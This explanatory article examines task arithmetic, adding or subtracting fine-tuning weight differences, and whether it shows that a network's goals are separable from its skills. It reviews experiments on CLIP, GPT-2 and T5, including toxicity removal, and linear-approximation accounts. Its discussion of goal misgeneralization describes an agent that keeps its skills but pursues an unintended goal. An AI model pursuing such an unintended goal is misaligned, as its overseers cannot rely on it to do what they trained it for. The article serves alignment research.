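# What task arithmetic on fine-tuned weights shows about separable goals in neural networks

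## What is a task vector, and why does it bear on whether goals are separable?

A task vector is the difference between a neural network's weights before and after fine-tuning. The weights are the numbers that determine what the network computes, and fine-tuning is extra training on a narrower set of data. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced task vectors and reported that adding one to a network's weights often gives the network the behaviour learned in fine-tuning, while subtracting it often removes that behaviour. Researchers call this task arithmetic.

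Task vectors bear on the AI safety question of whether a network's goals are separable from its skills. If subtracting a task vector can remove one behaviour from a network and leave the rest working, that behaviour may have been a separate component, and a goal might be one too. However, there are more mundane explanations for the same result.

### From base model to fine-tuned model

Training adjusts a network's weights in many small steps that lower a measure of error, the loss. A language model first goes through a long phase called pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model has learned a great deal, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base model Llama 3.1 405B was given the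 words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush and then continued with Florida politics, an internet gambling law and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped.

That further training is called fine-tuning, and there are two main kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply examples of the output they want, and training makes the model more likely to produce each token in those examples given the tokens before it. In fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, the model produces whole responses, which are scored, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score can come from a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right. *Training language models to follow instructions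 with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, applied supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning to GPT-3. It also added a penalty when the model's output probabilities drifted from those of the supervised model, which limited changes to the weights only indirectly.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each fine-tuned copy of GPT-3 adds another 175 billion numbers to store. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which requires much less storage. Most weights are in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W0 and learns an update to it as the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W0 + BA. If W0 has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, with the rank r far smaller than d or k. For a square matrix with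 12,288 rows, a size used in GPT-3, a full update has about 151 million entries. At rank 2, B and A have 49,152 in total, and Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can be enough. BA is in effect a task vector for the one matrix it changes, and Hu and colleagues pointed out that a user can switch a deployed model to another task by subtracting BA and adding a different product.

### The arithmetic

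Let θ0 stand for all the weights of the base model and θ* for the weights after fine-tuning on some task. The task vector is

τ = θ* − θ0

and the subtraction runs weight by weight. An edited model has the weights

θ0 + λτ

where λ is the scaling coefficient (some papers write α). At λ = 0 this is the base model, and at λ = 1 it is the fine-tuned model. Values in between give a partial dose. A negative λ moves the weights the opposite way from fine-tuning, which is negation. To combine several tasks, one sums their vectors before adding them to the base. Ilharco and colleagues picked λ by trying values on validation data that they had held out from training.

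For example, a toy network multiplies its input by one weight, then multiplies the result by a second. Its base weights are (2.0, 1.0). If fine-tuning separately from this base ends at (2.4, 1.1) for task A and (1.8, 1.5) for task B, subtracting the base weights gives the task vectors τA = (0.4, 0.1) and τB = (−0.2, 0.5).

| Model | Weights | Output for an input of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base, θ0 | (2.0, 1.0) | 2.00 |
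| Fine-tuned on A, θ0 + τA | (2.4, 1.1) | 2.64 |
| Fine-tuned on B, θ0 + τB | (1.8, 1.5) | 2.70 |
| Half of A, θ0 + 0.5τA | (2.2, 1.05) | 2.31 |
| A negated, θ0 − τA | (1.6, 0.9) | 1.44 |
| A and B together, θ0 + τA + τB | (2.2, 1.6) | 3.52 |

Part of this follows from how τA is defined. Adding τA to the base must give the model fine-tuned on A, and subtracting it again must give back the base. But no training run produced the weights in the last three rows, and the definition doesn't guarantee that a network with those weights would work at all. Such networks often do work, and this finding needs an explanation.

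The weights in the table add exactly, but the changes in output do not. τA alone raises the output by 0.64 and τB alone raises it by 0.70, for a sum of 1.34, but together they raise it by 1.52 because the network multiplies the two weights. If both vectors shrink to a tenth of their length, the discrepancy falls from 0.18 to 0.0018, a hundredth of its size, while the changes in output fall only to about a tenth. For small enough vectors, the changes in output therefore nearly add.

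The operation also assumes that the same position in two lists of weights means the same thing. Both models must therefore have the same architecture, and in the experiments of Ilharco and colleagues both always came from the same base. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey of methods for combining several models into one, explain why the shared base matters. Reordering the units inside a layer and rewiring their connections to match changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. Networks trained from separate random starts end up with unrelated orderings, whereas fine-tuning from one base keeps the base's ordering.

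### Objectives and capabilities

A system's objective, or goal, is what its behaviour tends to bring about across situations, including ones absent from training. A capability is something the system can do if its behaviour is directed at it. The two are easiest to distinguish when a system keeps its capabilities in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues built an example of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

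The researchers trained an agent, a network that chooses actions, on an arcade-style game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agent still navigated the levels capably, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end.

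The agent stayed competent but pursued the wrong goal, whereas an agent that had lost its skills would have died or got stuck. This is goal misgeneralization, in which capabilities carry over to a new situation but the intended goal does not. The reward was correct throughout training, but reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end required the same actions, so success did not distinguish the two goals. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it.

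The distinction matters because fixing one failure can make the other worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two internal models, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that rates those outcomes. Improving the predictions would normally fix incompetence, but if the ratings are skewed, it makes the agent more effective at getting the wrong outcome.

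All of this relies on inferring a goal from behaviour, which is uncertain. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall that closes each level. Langosco and colleagues had to run extra tests to check, and the results favoured "move right". *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) is more sceptical, arguing that no one could yet show conclusively that such systems had learned a goal of this kind, and that in real settings a wrong goal may often look like incompetence.

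Definitions of a model's goal differ in how much internal structure they require. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) provisionally calls a model capable of a task if it can learn to do the task well with little tuning compared with learning it from scratch. It calls the model's behaviour consistent with a goal if the model already does the corresponding task well without tuning, and it requires no internal representation of the goal. This suits the paper's purpose but is too broad for judging whether goals are separable, because every successful task vector would count as a change of goal. If a short fine-tuning run teaches a model to do X well, these definitions imply that the model was already capable of X and that the task vector changed only which goals its behaviour is consistent with.

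In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define a stricter notion of a goal, the "mesa-objective", as a criterion that a network represents internally and uses to search among possible outputs or plans. They contrast it with the "behavioral objective", which is whatever a system's behaviour appears to optimize, and which even a bottle cap has in a trivial sense. A network may have no mesa-objective, and its input-output behaviour alone is not enough to determine whether it has one. The claim that goals are separable components is also about internal structure, even if that structure is looser than a search.

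### What a separate goal would make possible

If the objective occupied its own part of the network, engineers could inspect, remove or replace it without losing the network's skills. The proposal in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) depends on this kind of separation. Engineers would find the network's internal concept of whatever people want it to pursue, find the general-purpose search process that does its planning, and rewire the search to aim at that concept. People would still have to choose the right target, but they would no longer have to worry that training had instilled a different one.

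The proposal assumes that the same planning machinery can serve any goal. A commenter on the post doubted this, using the chess program Stockfish as an example. Stockfish's search could in principle serve any goal, but it is fast because it uses specialized rules for judging whether a move helps to win. Someone who wanted it to maximize its number of pawns instead would have to discard those rules, along with its tables of solved endgames. Wentworth, replying to a similar worry from another commenter, said that many shortcuts depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. For example, straight-line distance is a useful guide in a maze wherever the exit is. If most skills are specialized to a goal, as Stockfish's are, removing the goal will damage them, however precisely it is removed.

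Another problem is finding the part of the network that holds the goal. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* divides the job into locating the goal and changing its content. It calls the second step complicated because it requires knowing both which goal to install and how the agent would encode it. The first step can fail too. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* found no retargetable goal-directed reasoning even in a small agent, only partly retargetable reflexes. A task vector would avoid the need to locate the goal. It is made by fine-tuning a model towards an objective and subtracting the base model's weights, so it contains everything the training changed, wherever in the network those changes are. It can then be subtracted from a model without anyone understanding what it encodes.

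### Three readings of the arithmetic

Ilharco and colleagues define a "task" as a dataset and a loss function. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, define it as a set of inputs, a probability distribution over them, and a target function that gives the right output for each. Neither definition covers what the network should do on any other input, where objectives that agree on the training inputs can differ. The CoinRun training levels and their reward make up a single task in this sense, and at least two objectives fit it. So knowing which dataset a vector came from is not enough to tell which objective, if any, it carries. The founding experiments also took their vectors from supervised fine-tuning, and Langosco and colleagues note that failures of goal and failures of capability are hard to distinguish in that setting.

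On the most ambitious reading of task arithmetic, task vectors expose separable components of a network, and some of these components are objectives. Ilharco and colleagues support part of this reading when they describe adding and deleting capabilities in a "modular" manner, but they do not make this claim about objectives. If the reading is correct, subtracting a vector trained towards an objective should remove the objective even in situations that the fine-tuning data never covered, while preserving the skills that served it.

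The deflationary reading is that fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, and that small changes near a base model combine almost linearly whatever they happen to encode. In symbols,

f(x; θ0 + τ) ≈ f(x; θ0) + τ · ∇f(x; θ0)

where f is the network's output on an input x and the gradient ∇f measures how sensitive that output is to each weight at θ0. Where the approximation holds, the effects of two vectors add up, as they nearly do in the toy network once its vectors shrink to a tenth. Song and Zheng lend this some plausibility, since they describe fine-tuning as a relatively small movement that stays in the same low-loss region as the base model. Goals have no special place in this account. It predicts that the arithmetic will get worse as the vectors get longer.

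Near-linearity doesn't fully explain why task arithmetic works. It implies that the effects of two vectors add, but the vectors can still interfere if task B's vector changes the outputs on task A's inputs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore propose a different condition, weight disentanglement, under which each vector changes the network's output only on its own task's inputs. A network can meet this condition without being linear. The separation would then be between kinds of input, such as handwritten digits and satellite photographs. But an objective applies across kinds of input. For example, the CoinRun agent headed right in levels it had never seen. Two objectives can also conflict on the same input, where separation by input doesn't help. Weight disentanglement could therefore explain why task arithmetic works without supporting the idea that goals are separable.

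## What happens when task vectors are added, subtracted or combined by analogy?

All three readings must explain the same experiments, most of them from Ilharco and colleagues. They used CLIP, an OpenAI model that classifies a picture by comparing it with short text descriptions, and two families of language models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's T5. They subtracted single vectors, added several together, and combined the vectors of three related tasks to build vectors for tasks with little or no data.

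### Subtracting an image task

The CLIP experiments used eight classification tasks: car models, textures, traffic signs, scenes, two sets of satellite images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographed house numbers (SVHN). Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each task for 2,000 steps. CLIP takes its class names as text, so no copy needed a new output layer, and all eight task vectors covered the same weights.

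They then subtracted each vector from the base model and measured accuracy on the matching task. Their control task was ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. They tried scaling coefficients from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the largest one that preserved at least 95% of the model's original ImageNet accuracy. For the largest CLIP model, ViT-L/14, the averages over the eight tasks were as follows.

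| ViT-L/14 | Target task accuracy (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the task | 94.0 | 72.6 |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0 | 72.9 |
| Random vector applied | 60.9 | 72.9 |
| Gradient ascent on the task | 3.9 | 16.3 |

The random vector had the same length as the task vector in every layer. It lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points, as much as negation did, but lowered accuracy on the target task by only 3.9 points, compared with 45.8 for negation. This rules out the explanation that any change of this size would damage a narrow task before a broad one, and shows that the vector's direction matters.

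Gradient ascent is fine-tuning in reverse, because each step raises the loss on the target task. It removed almost all of the model's accuracy on that task, but also most of its accuracy on ImageNet. Negation looks much better beside it, though the comparison is a little unfair because gradient ascent ran to the end without any constraint. In an appendix, Ilharco and colleagues also tested models at points on the straight line between the weights of the base model and those of the gradient-ascent model. These had a better trade-off between forgetting and ImageNet accuracy than negation did.

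The loss on ImageNet is also small partly because the rule for choosing the coefficient excludes any edit that does more damage, so the main finding is how far accuracy on the target task falls within that limit. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, repeated the operation on CLIP and related models with the coefficient fixed at 1 and added a second control, CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. Accuracy on the removed task fell from 58.3% to 28.2%, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 71.5% to 70.0%. But accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 77.0% to 63.5%, which they would have missed with ImageNet as the only control.

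The effect of subtraction varied widely between tasks. On ViT-L/14, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 2.7% on MNIST but only from 68.3% to 50.8% on the scenes of SUN397. Subtraction tended to work better on tasks that fine-tuning had improved more. It worked well for reading text in pictures but less well for recognizing celebrities, which fine-tuning had improved only slightly. Excluding categories that overlap with ImageNet's made little difference, although Ilharco and colleagues had suspected that this overlap made scenes hard to remove.

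Removing a behaviour by negation is reportedly harder when the model already shows that behaviour strongly. If a base model already pursued a goal reliably, further training towards it might change little, and the resulting vector would be a poor guide to what to subtract.

The edited network scored 2.7% on MNIST. The ten digits are about equally common, so a network that guessed at random, or always gave the same answer, would score about 10%. A network with no information about the digits could not avoid the right answer so consistently, so the edited network's wrong answers must still depend on which digit is in the picture. At least for this task, negation seems to have made the network use information about the digit to produce wrong labels, rather than erasing a component.

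Later work reproduces the main result. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, ran the same benchmark with the same 95% rule on ViT-L/14. Accuracy on the target tasks fell from 65.5% to 20.6%, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.7%. Negation was much weaker on language tasks, which they tested with three sizes of T5. Average accuracy started between 52% and 56% and fell by only 10 to 13 points, although accuracy on the control task hardly changed. None of the other editing methods they tested did much better on T5, and they concluded that language tasks are inherently harder to remove in this way.

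### Subtracting toxicity

The experiment on abusive text is the most relevant of the founding experiments. How often a language model writes such text is closer to a tendency, and so to a goal, than image tasks are, since those test an ability.

Ilharco and colleagues took the comments that scored above 0.8 for toxicity from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on these for five passes, using ordinary next-token prediction. The resulting model wrote toxic text 57% of the time. They subtracted the base model's weights from this model's weights to get a toxicity vector, then subtracted multiples of that vector from the base model.

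To measure the effect, they had each model write 1,000 passages after the opening words "I don't care if this is controversial", chosen to encourage toxic output, and scored the passages for toxicity with a classifier called Detoxify. As a control, they measured perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. At a perplexity of 16, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. They kept the largest coefficient that held perplexity within 0.5 of the base model's.

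| GPT-2 Large | Toxic passages (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57 | 16.6 |
| Toxicity vector subtracted | 0.8 | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8 | 17.2 |
| Random vector applied | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0 | over 10 billion |

Negation cut toxic passages from 48 in 1,000 to 8. Fine-tuning the model on comments with toxicity scores below 0.2, the obvious alternative, left 18 and raised perplexity more. With counts this small, the gap between 8 and 18 could partly be luck, but the drop from 48 is too large to be luck. The effect was weaker in smaller models. The share of toxic passages fell from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small.

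Detoxify can detect a change in how often the model writes overtly abusive text after a given opening. It scores only the text, so it cannot distinguish a model that has lost the ability to write abuse from one that has become less likely to do so. Its scores also mean very little when the text is gibberish, as it presumably was for the gradient-ascent model, which had a perplexity above 10 billion. None of that model's passages counted as toxic, but their average toxicity score was 0.45, against 0.06 for the base model.

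The perplexity control is good at detecting that sort of failure but much less sensitive to subtler changes. In the second row of the table, fine-tuning on toxic comments made the model's output toxic more than half the time but raised its perplexity by just 0.2. A model's predictions on encyclopaedia articles can stay almost the same while its behaviour elsewhere changes a lot, so low perplexity is weak evidence that an edit preserved the model's other behaviour, including its ability to answer questions or reason.

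In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) used broader measures on LLaMA-2-7B, a larger and more recent model from Meta. Plain negation reduced its toxicity score from 51.4 to 17.3 on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings for the model to continue, but only from 79.1 to 73.1 on ToxiGen, a dataset focused on implicit hate speech. Average accuracy on four tests of knowledge and reasoning also dropped from 35.9% to 31.5%, with the largest loss, from 39.0% to 30.1%, on a set of hard reasoning problems. The edit therefore left much of the toxicity in place and damaged skills that have no obvious connection to it.

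They partly fixed this by comparing the toxicity vectors with those of seven unrelated fine-tuned models, whose training data included physics books and instruction-following examples, and removing the directions that the vectors shared. Subtracting what was left lowered the ToxiGen score to 32.1 and the RealToxicityPrompts score to 5.9, with average accuracy on the four tests at 34% to 35%. A vector from toxic comments evidently contains much besides toxicity, some of which other fine-tuning runs also produce, so naming a vector after its training data can be misleading.

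Researchers have since also used negation to target untruthful answers, social bias and hallucination. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) lists these among the method's safety uses.

### Adding tasks together

If task vectors barely interfere with each other, adding several to one base model should give it all the corresponding abilities. Ilharco and colleagues tested this with the same eight image tasks. Some tasks are harder than others, so they reported normalized accuracy, which is the combined model's accuracy on a task divided by that of a model fine-tuned on that task alone. If the fine-tuned model gets 90% of the images right and the combined model gets 81%, normalized accuracy is 90%.

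Adding two vectors kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average. With all eight vectors, the best combined model kept 91.2%, while a model fine-tuned on all eight tasks at once kept 99.4%. Ordinary training can therefore fit the eight tasks into one network with almost no loss, and the shortfall of about eight points comes from training them separately and adding the results.

Each sum used one scaling coefficient for all its vectors, and values between 0.3 and 0.5 were often close to the best. At 0.4, the sum adds only 40% of each specialist's weight change to the base model, yet the combined model does well. It would therefore be misleading to describe the combined model as a network with eight complete modules plugged in.

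Ilharco and colleagues speculated that adding task vectors works because the vectors point in nearly unrelated directions. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Most pairs were close to 0. The largest values were between similar tasks, such as the two collections of satellite images, or MNIST and SVHN. However, being at right angles does not guarantee that two vectors have separate effects on the network's output.

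Adding two task vectors to the pretrained model, each scaled by 0.5, gives exactly the average of the two fine-tuned models' weights. "Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" also compares this averaged model with an ensemble, which runs both fine-tuned models separately and averages their outputs. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracies of the two methods had a correlation of 0.99, and the ensemble was slightly more accurate on average. Averaging weights would be equivalent to averaging outputs if the network's output were linear in its weights, so the result fits the deflationary reading.

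The eight-task result depends heavily on model size. Iurada and colleagues got 90.1% normalized accuracy on ViT-L/14, close to the original figure, but only 76.9% on the smallest CLIP model, ViT-B/32. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Optimization Stagnation*, report similar figures of 87.9% and 77.2%. The average can also hide tasks on which the combined model does worse than the base model. In the results that Damirchi and colleagues give for ViT-B/32, adding all eight vectors raised accuracy on MNIST from 48.3% to 97.3%. But it lowered accuracy on SUN397 from 63.2% to 55.3% and on car models from 59.6% to 54.9%, even though the sum included a vector trained for each of those two tasks.

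More elaborate methods close most of the gap. Wang and colleagues reached roughly 100% by training the vectors to interfere less and then learning a separate coefficient for each block of weights. This requires much more optimization than adding the vectors, and it is weaker evidence that ordinary fine-tuning produces separate parts.

Ilharco and colleagues also tested addition on language tasks, using six T5 models that other people had trained and shared publicly on Hugging Face. The tasks included judging the sentiment of film reviews, answering questions and summarizing news. Models made by adding two task vectors kept an average of 96.7% of the specialists' performance, though results varied more than for the image tasks. This test is stronger in one respect, because nobody had trained the T5 models to be combined by addition.

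They also searched 427 shared models for vectors that could improve T5 models already fine-tuned, each on one of four language tasks. Adding the best vectors raised the average score from 78.1 to 78.6. Vectors from other tasks can therefore improve a fine-tuned model, but half a point is a small gain from such a wide search.

### Building a task by analogy

The third operation is for a task with little or no data of its own. If task A is to task B as task C is to task D, the vector for D should be roughly

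τ_D ≈ τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A)

Subtracting task vector A from task vector B is supposed to cancel what they have in common and leave only their difference, which can then be added to task vector C.

Suppose someone wants a model that judges whether Yelp reviews are positive or negative but has labels only for Amazon reviews. Ilharco and colleagues made three vectors from the same T5 base model. They fine-tuned one copy to classify labelled Amazon reviews. They fine-tuned two others to continue unlabelled text, one on Amazon reviews and one on Yelp reviews. The vector for the missing task is then

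τ(Yelp, sentiment) ≈ τ(Amazon, sentiment) + [τ(Yelp, text) − τ(Amazon, text)]

Subtracting the Amazon text vector from the Yelp text vector gives the change from Amazon's kind of writing to Yelp's. The sentiment vector had one scaling coefficient and the two text vectors shared another. Giving the sentiment vector more weight worked better.

On Yelp reviews, the medium-sized T5 scored 92.3% after fine-tuning on Amazon labels alone, 93.0% with the analogy, and 93.4% after fine-tuning on real Yelp labels. With Amazon as the target, the corresponding scores were 90.8%, 92.7% and 93.2%. The analogy improved the score in all six combinations of model size and target, by 0.1 to 1.9 points.

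The comparison with Amazon labels alone isolates what the bracketed term adds. It adds little, since most of the ability to judge Yelp reviews was already in the Amazon vector. The range of coefficients for the text vectors included zero, which would give back the model trained on Amazon. With that option available, an improvement of 0.1 points is hardly evidence that the term helps, though an improvement of 1.9 is more convincing.

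A second experiment used photographs and sketches. Ilharco and colleagues took 125 categories that appear both in ImageNet and in a collection of human drawings, and divided them into two halves. In their simplified example, one half is dogs and the other is lions, so the vector for sketches of lions is

τ(sketched lion) ≈ τ(sketched dog) + [τ(photographed lion) − τ(photographed dog)]

"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" left out each of the four groups in turn and built the missing group's vector from the other three. Accuracy on the missing group rose by an average of 3.4 percentage points over three CLIP models, about as much as collecting and labelling a hundred examples would have added. Sketches gained about 6 points on average and photographs about half a point. These gains are measured against the base model, so some may come from the sketched-dog vector alone, which could have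 made CLIP better at sketches in general.

In the smallest experiment, Ilharco and colleagues collected 50 pictures each of kings, queens, men and women. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on each category to label its pictures with a new category name, "something". They then combined the task vectors from three categories to recognize the fourth. On ViT-L/14, accuracy for kings rose from 0% to 100%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.5% to 74.5%.

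This arithmetic resembles the famous word-vector analogy in which king minus man plus woman lands near queen. The result is weak evidence that the arithmetic isolated royalty or gender, because the network never had to tell a king from a queen. It only had to choose between "something" and the 1,000 ImageNet categories, so a network that had learned to answer "something" for any picture of a person would probably also have done well.

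### When the arithmetic works

All these experiments relied on a shared architecture and a scaling coefficient chosen on validation data. The best coefficient varied a lot between combinations, but trying a new value requires no further training.

The models also need a common base. When Park and Cho copied task vectors unchanged into a different model with the same architecture, accuracy on the two added tasks stayed at 56.7% and 56.0%. Adding vectors to the model they came from raised accuracy on both tasks by about 20 points.

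Park and Cho then tried to avoid this restriction by recording how fine-tuning changed a model's similarity scores between pictures and text descriptions, and editing another model to reproduce those changes instead of copying weights. Addition and subtraction worked across six families of models, but analogy did not. A change in behaviour can therefore transfer to a model where the corresponding change in weights is useless. This counts against treating a task vector as a portable description of a task, since its effect depends on the network it is applied to.

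The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, affects how well task vectors combine. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP at a low rate and found that higher rates reduced the accuracy of combined models faster than that of individual ones. They therefore advised more caution with high rates when making task vectors, and suggested that high rates might explain some of the variation in the language results, which came from models that other people had trained. They also found that the vectors' direction was close to the final one well before fine-tuning ended. For MNIST and the satellite images of EuroSAT, vectors from the first few hundred steps added together about as well as the final ones.

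### What would count as evidence about a goal

None of these experiments involved an agent with an identifiable objective, but the same operations could be applied to one. Suppose researchers took an agent that sometimes went for the coin in CoinRun, fine-tuned a copy to pursue it reliably, and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original agent. If the agent then collected fewer coins, there would be at least three possible explanations: it had become indifferent to coins, it had started avoiding them, or it had become worse at the game. Only indifference, with the agent's play otherwise intact, would look like the removal of a goal. The MNIST result makes avoidance a serious possibility, and counting the coins collected would not show which explanation was right.

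Adding vectors would reveal less. Suppose one vector trained an agent to collect coins and another trained it to reach the right-hand wall. If the combined agent did both in levels where the coin was next to the wall, that would show the two behaviours can coexist in one set of weights, but not what the agent was pursuing, because both objectives would lead to the same moves. Researchers would have to put the coin and the wall in opposite directions to find out. The image experiments have no such conflict, since each picture belongs to one dataset and has one correct label.

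An analogy could be a better test. Researchers could train one agent to collect coins in caves, a second to move around in caves without coins, and a third to move around in forests without coins. They would subtract the second agent's task vector from the third's, add the result to the first's, and put the resulting agent in a forest. If it sought coins there and an agent with only the first vector did not, the change that produced coin-seeking would be at least partly independent of the change that adapted the agent to its surroundings, which would be some evidence for a reusable component. But a nearly linear network could produce the same result because the effects of the vectors add up, so the researchers would still need to check whether the agent sought coins in situations that none of the training had covered.

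## Does task arithmetic work because fine-tuning is nearly linear?

Near-linearity only partly explains why task arithmetic works. It would account for addition, subtraction and analogy together, without assuming that a network has separate parts. But ordinary fine-tuning moves a network's output far from the linear prediction, and the effects of different task vectors still roughly add when the vectors are short.

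### The linear explanation and its error

A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a known point, using first its slope there, then its curvature, then finer corrections. For a network's output on one fixed input, the expansion is

f(θ0 + τ) = f(θ0) + τ·g + ½ τᵀHτ + …

Here g is the gradient at θ0, and H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives. Each entry shows how fast the sensitivity to one weight changes as another weight moves.

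On the deflationary reading, the terms after τ·g are negligible. Adding two vectors then changes the output by (τA + τB)·g, which is the change from A plus the change from B. Subtracting a vector changes the output by −τ·g, the reverse of the change from fine-tuning. The changes also add and subtract in an analogy such as τC + τB − τA.

Curvature spoils the result. With both vectors applied, the expansion gives

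change from both = change from A alone + change from B alone + τAᵀHτB + …

The last term written out is the cross term, the leading part of the interaction between the vectors. It shrinks with the square of the scaling coefficient, so the discrepancy in the earlier toy network fell to a hundredth when its vectors shrank to a tenth. Eight vectors form 28 pairs, each with a cross term, which is one reason to expect sums of many vectors to need small coefficients.

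Vector A also has its own curvature term, ½τAᵀHτA, but the change from A alone already includes it. A vector's effect on the output can therefore be strongly non-linear and still add cleanly to another vector's effect. This explains much of the apparent disagreement between the experiments below.

### A toy case

With an input of 1, the earlier toy network computes f = a·b. At the starting weights a = 1 and b = 1, the output is 1 and its slope with respect to each weight is also 1. Vector A raises a, and vector B raises b by the same amount.

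| Increase in each weight | Linear prediction | Actual output | Cross term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.20 | 1.21 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The cross term is 5% of the predicted change in the first row and 50% in the second. All of the error comes from the interaction between the two weights, because the output is exactly linear in each weight when the other is fixed.

The two vectors change different weights, so they are at right angles, but their effects still interact because b multiplies whatever a produces. Two changes to a alone would point in the same direction, and their effects would add exactly. So near-zero cosine similarities between CLIP's task vectors don't guarantee that their effects are separate.

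### The tangent space and its kernel

Dropping the curved terms leaves a new model, f(θ0) + τ·g. It is linear in the weight change τ but still a complicated function of the input, because g depends on the input. The functions this model can produce as τ varies make up the network's tangent space at θ0.

Training is easy to describe there. A small step that raises the output on an input x′ moves the weights along that input's gradient, g(x′). The output on another input x then changes in proportion to

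k(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′)

The neural tangent kernel measures how much training on one input changes the output on another. If it is zero for two pictures, a small training step on the first does not change the output on the second.

For an infinitely wide network, the linear approximation is exact throughout training. Real networks are finite, and training one from scratch usually moves its weights too far for the approximation to hold. Fine-tuning often changes the weights very little, so the approximation is more likely to hold there. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trace the hypothesis that fine-tuning is linear to earlier research on averaging the weights of fine-tuned models. Weight-averaged models also closely matched ensembles in the founding experiments, which seemed to support the hypothesis.

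### Task vectors as gradients

Another explanation starts from the training process. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, analysed full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses the whole training set. One epoch, meaning one pass through the data, is then a single step. It moves the weights against the gradient of the loss L, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η, so the task vector after one epoch is

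τ = −η∇L(θ0)

Adding the vectors of several tasks with a scaling coefficient α gives

θ0 + α(τ1 + τ2 + …) = θ0 − αη(∇L1(θ0) + ∇L2(θ0) + …)

The right-hand side is one step of joint training on all the tasks, with learning rate αη. The equality is exact for any network whose loss has a gradient, however its parts are organised.

It doesn't guarantee that the step improves every task. With two tasks and a small step, the loss on task A changes by about

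−αη(|∇LA|² + ∇LA·∇LB)

The first part always lowers the loss. The second lowers it further if the two gradients point in similar directions and raises it if they point in opposing ones. Tasks can therefore interfere with each other even where the linear approximation is perfect.

By the same reasoning, subtracting a one-step task vector is one step of gradient ascent. Ilharco and colleagues found that a full run of gradient ascent ruined CLIP and GPT-2. The two methods differ over longer runs because the gradient in ordinary training shrinks as the loss approaches a minimum, which limits the length of the task vector, while gradient ascent has no such stopping point.

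With more than one step, adding vectors no longer matches joint training exactly. After the first step, each separately trained copy has different weights from the jointly trained model, so it follows a different gradient. Expanding two steps of both procedures gives the gap between them:

added vectors − joint training = αη² Σ Ht(gt − αG) + terms in η³

In this formula, gt and Ht are the gradient and Hessian of task t's loss at the base weights, G is the sum of the gradients over all tasks, and the sum runs over tasks. The terms proportional to η have cancelled. The remainder depends on the curvature of the losses and vanishes if they have none. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues prove a version for any number of steps. Their printed coefficient lacks the factor α and has the opposite sign, but the gap is of order η² either way.

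They also put an upper limit on this coefficient for feed-forward classifiers. The limit grows with the number of tasks, with roughly the square of the number of steps, and with the largest curvature and gradient along the way. For smooth activation functions, it also contains the cube of a product over layers, in which each layer's factor is the most it can stretch its input. With ten layers that can each double the length of their input, that product is 1,024 and its cube is about a billion. So the formula identifies what the error depends on but doesn't show that the error is small in a real network. It also doesn't cover transformers, the architecture of GPT-2, T5 and the CLIP models in these experiments.

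In ordinary fine-tuning, an epoch consists of many steps on small batches of data, so the exact result doesn't cover even the first epoch. Whether the account still holds approximately has to be tested. On seven image benchmarks, Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues found that models merged after a single epoch of fine-tuning performed about as well as models merged after full training. The first epoch also accounted for the largest share of the total gradient length over five epochs.

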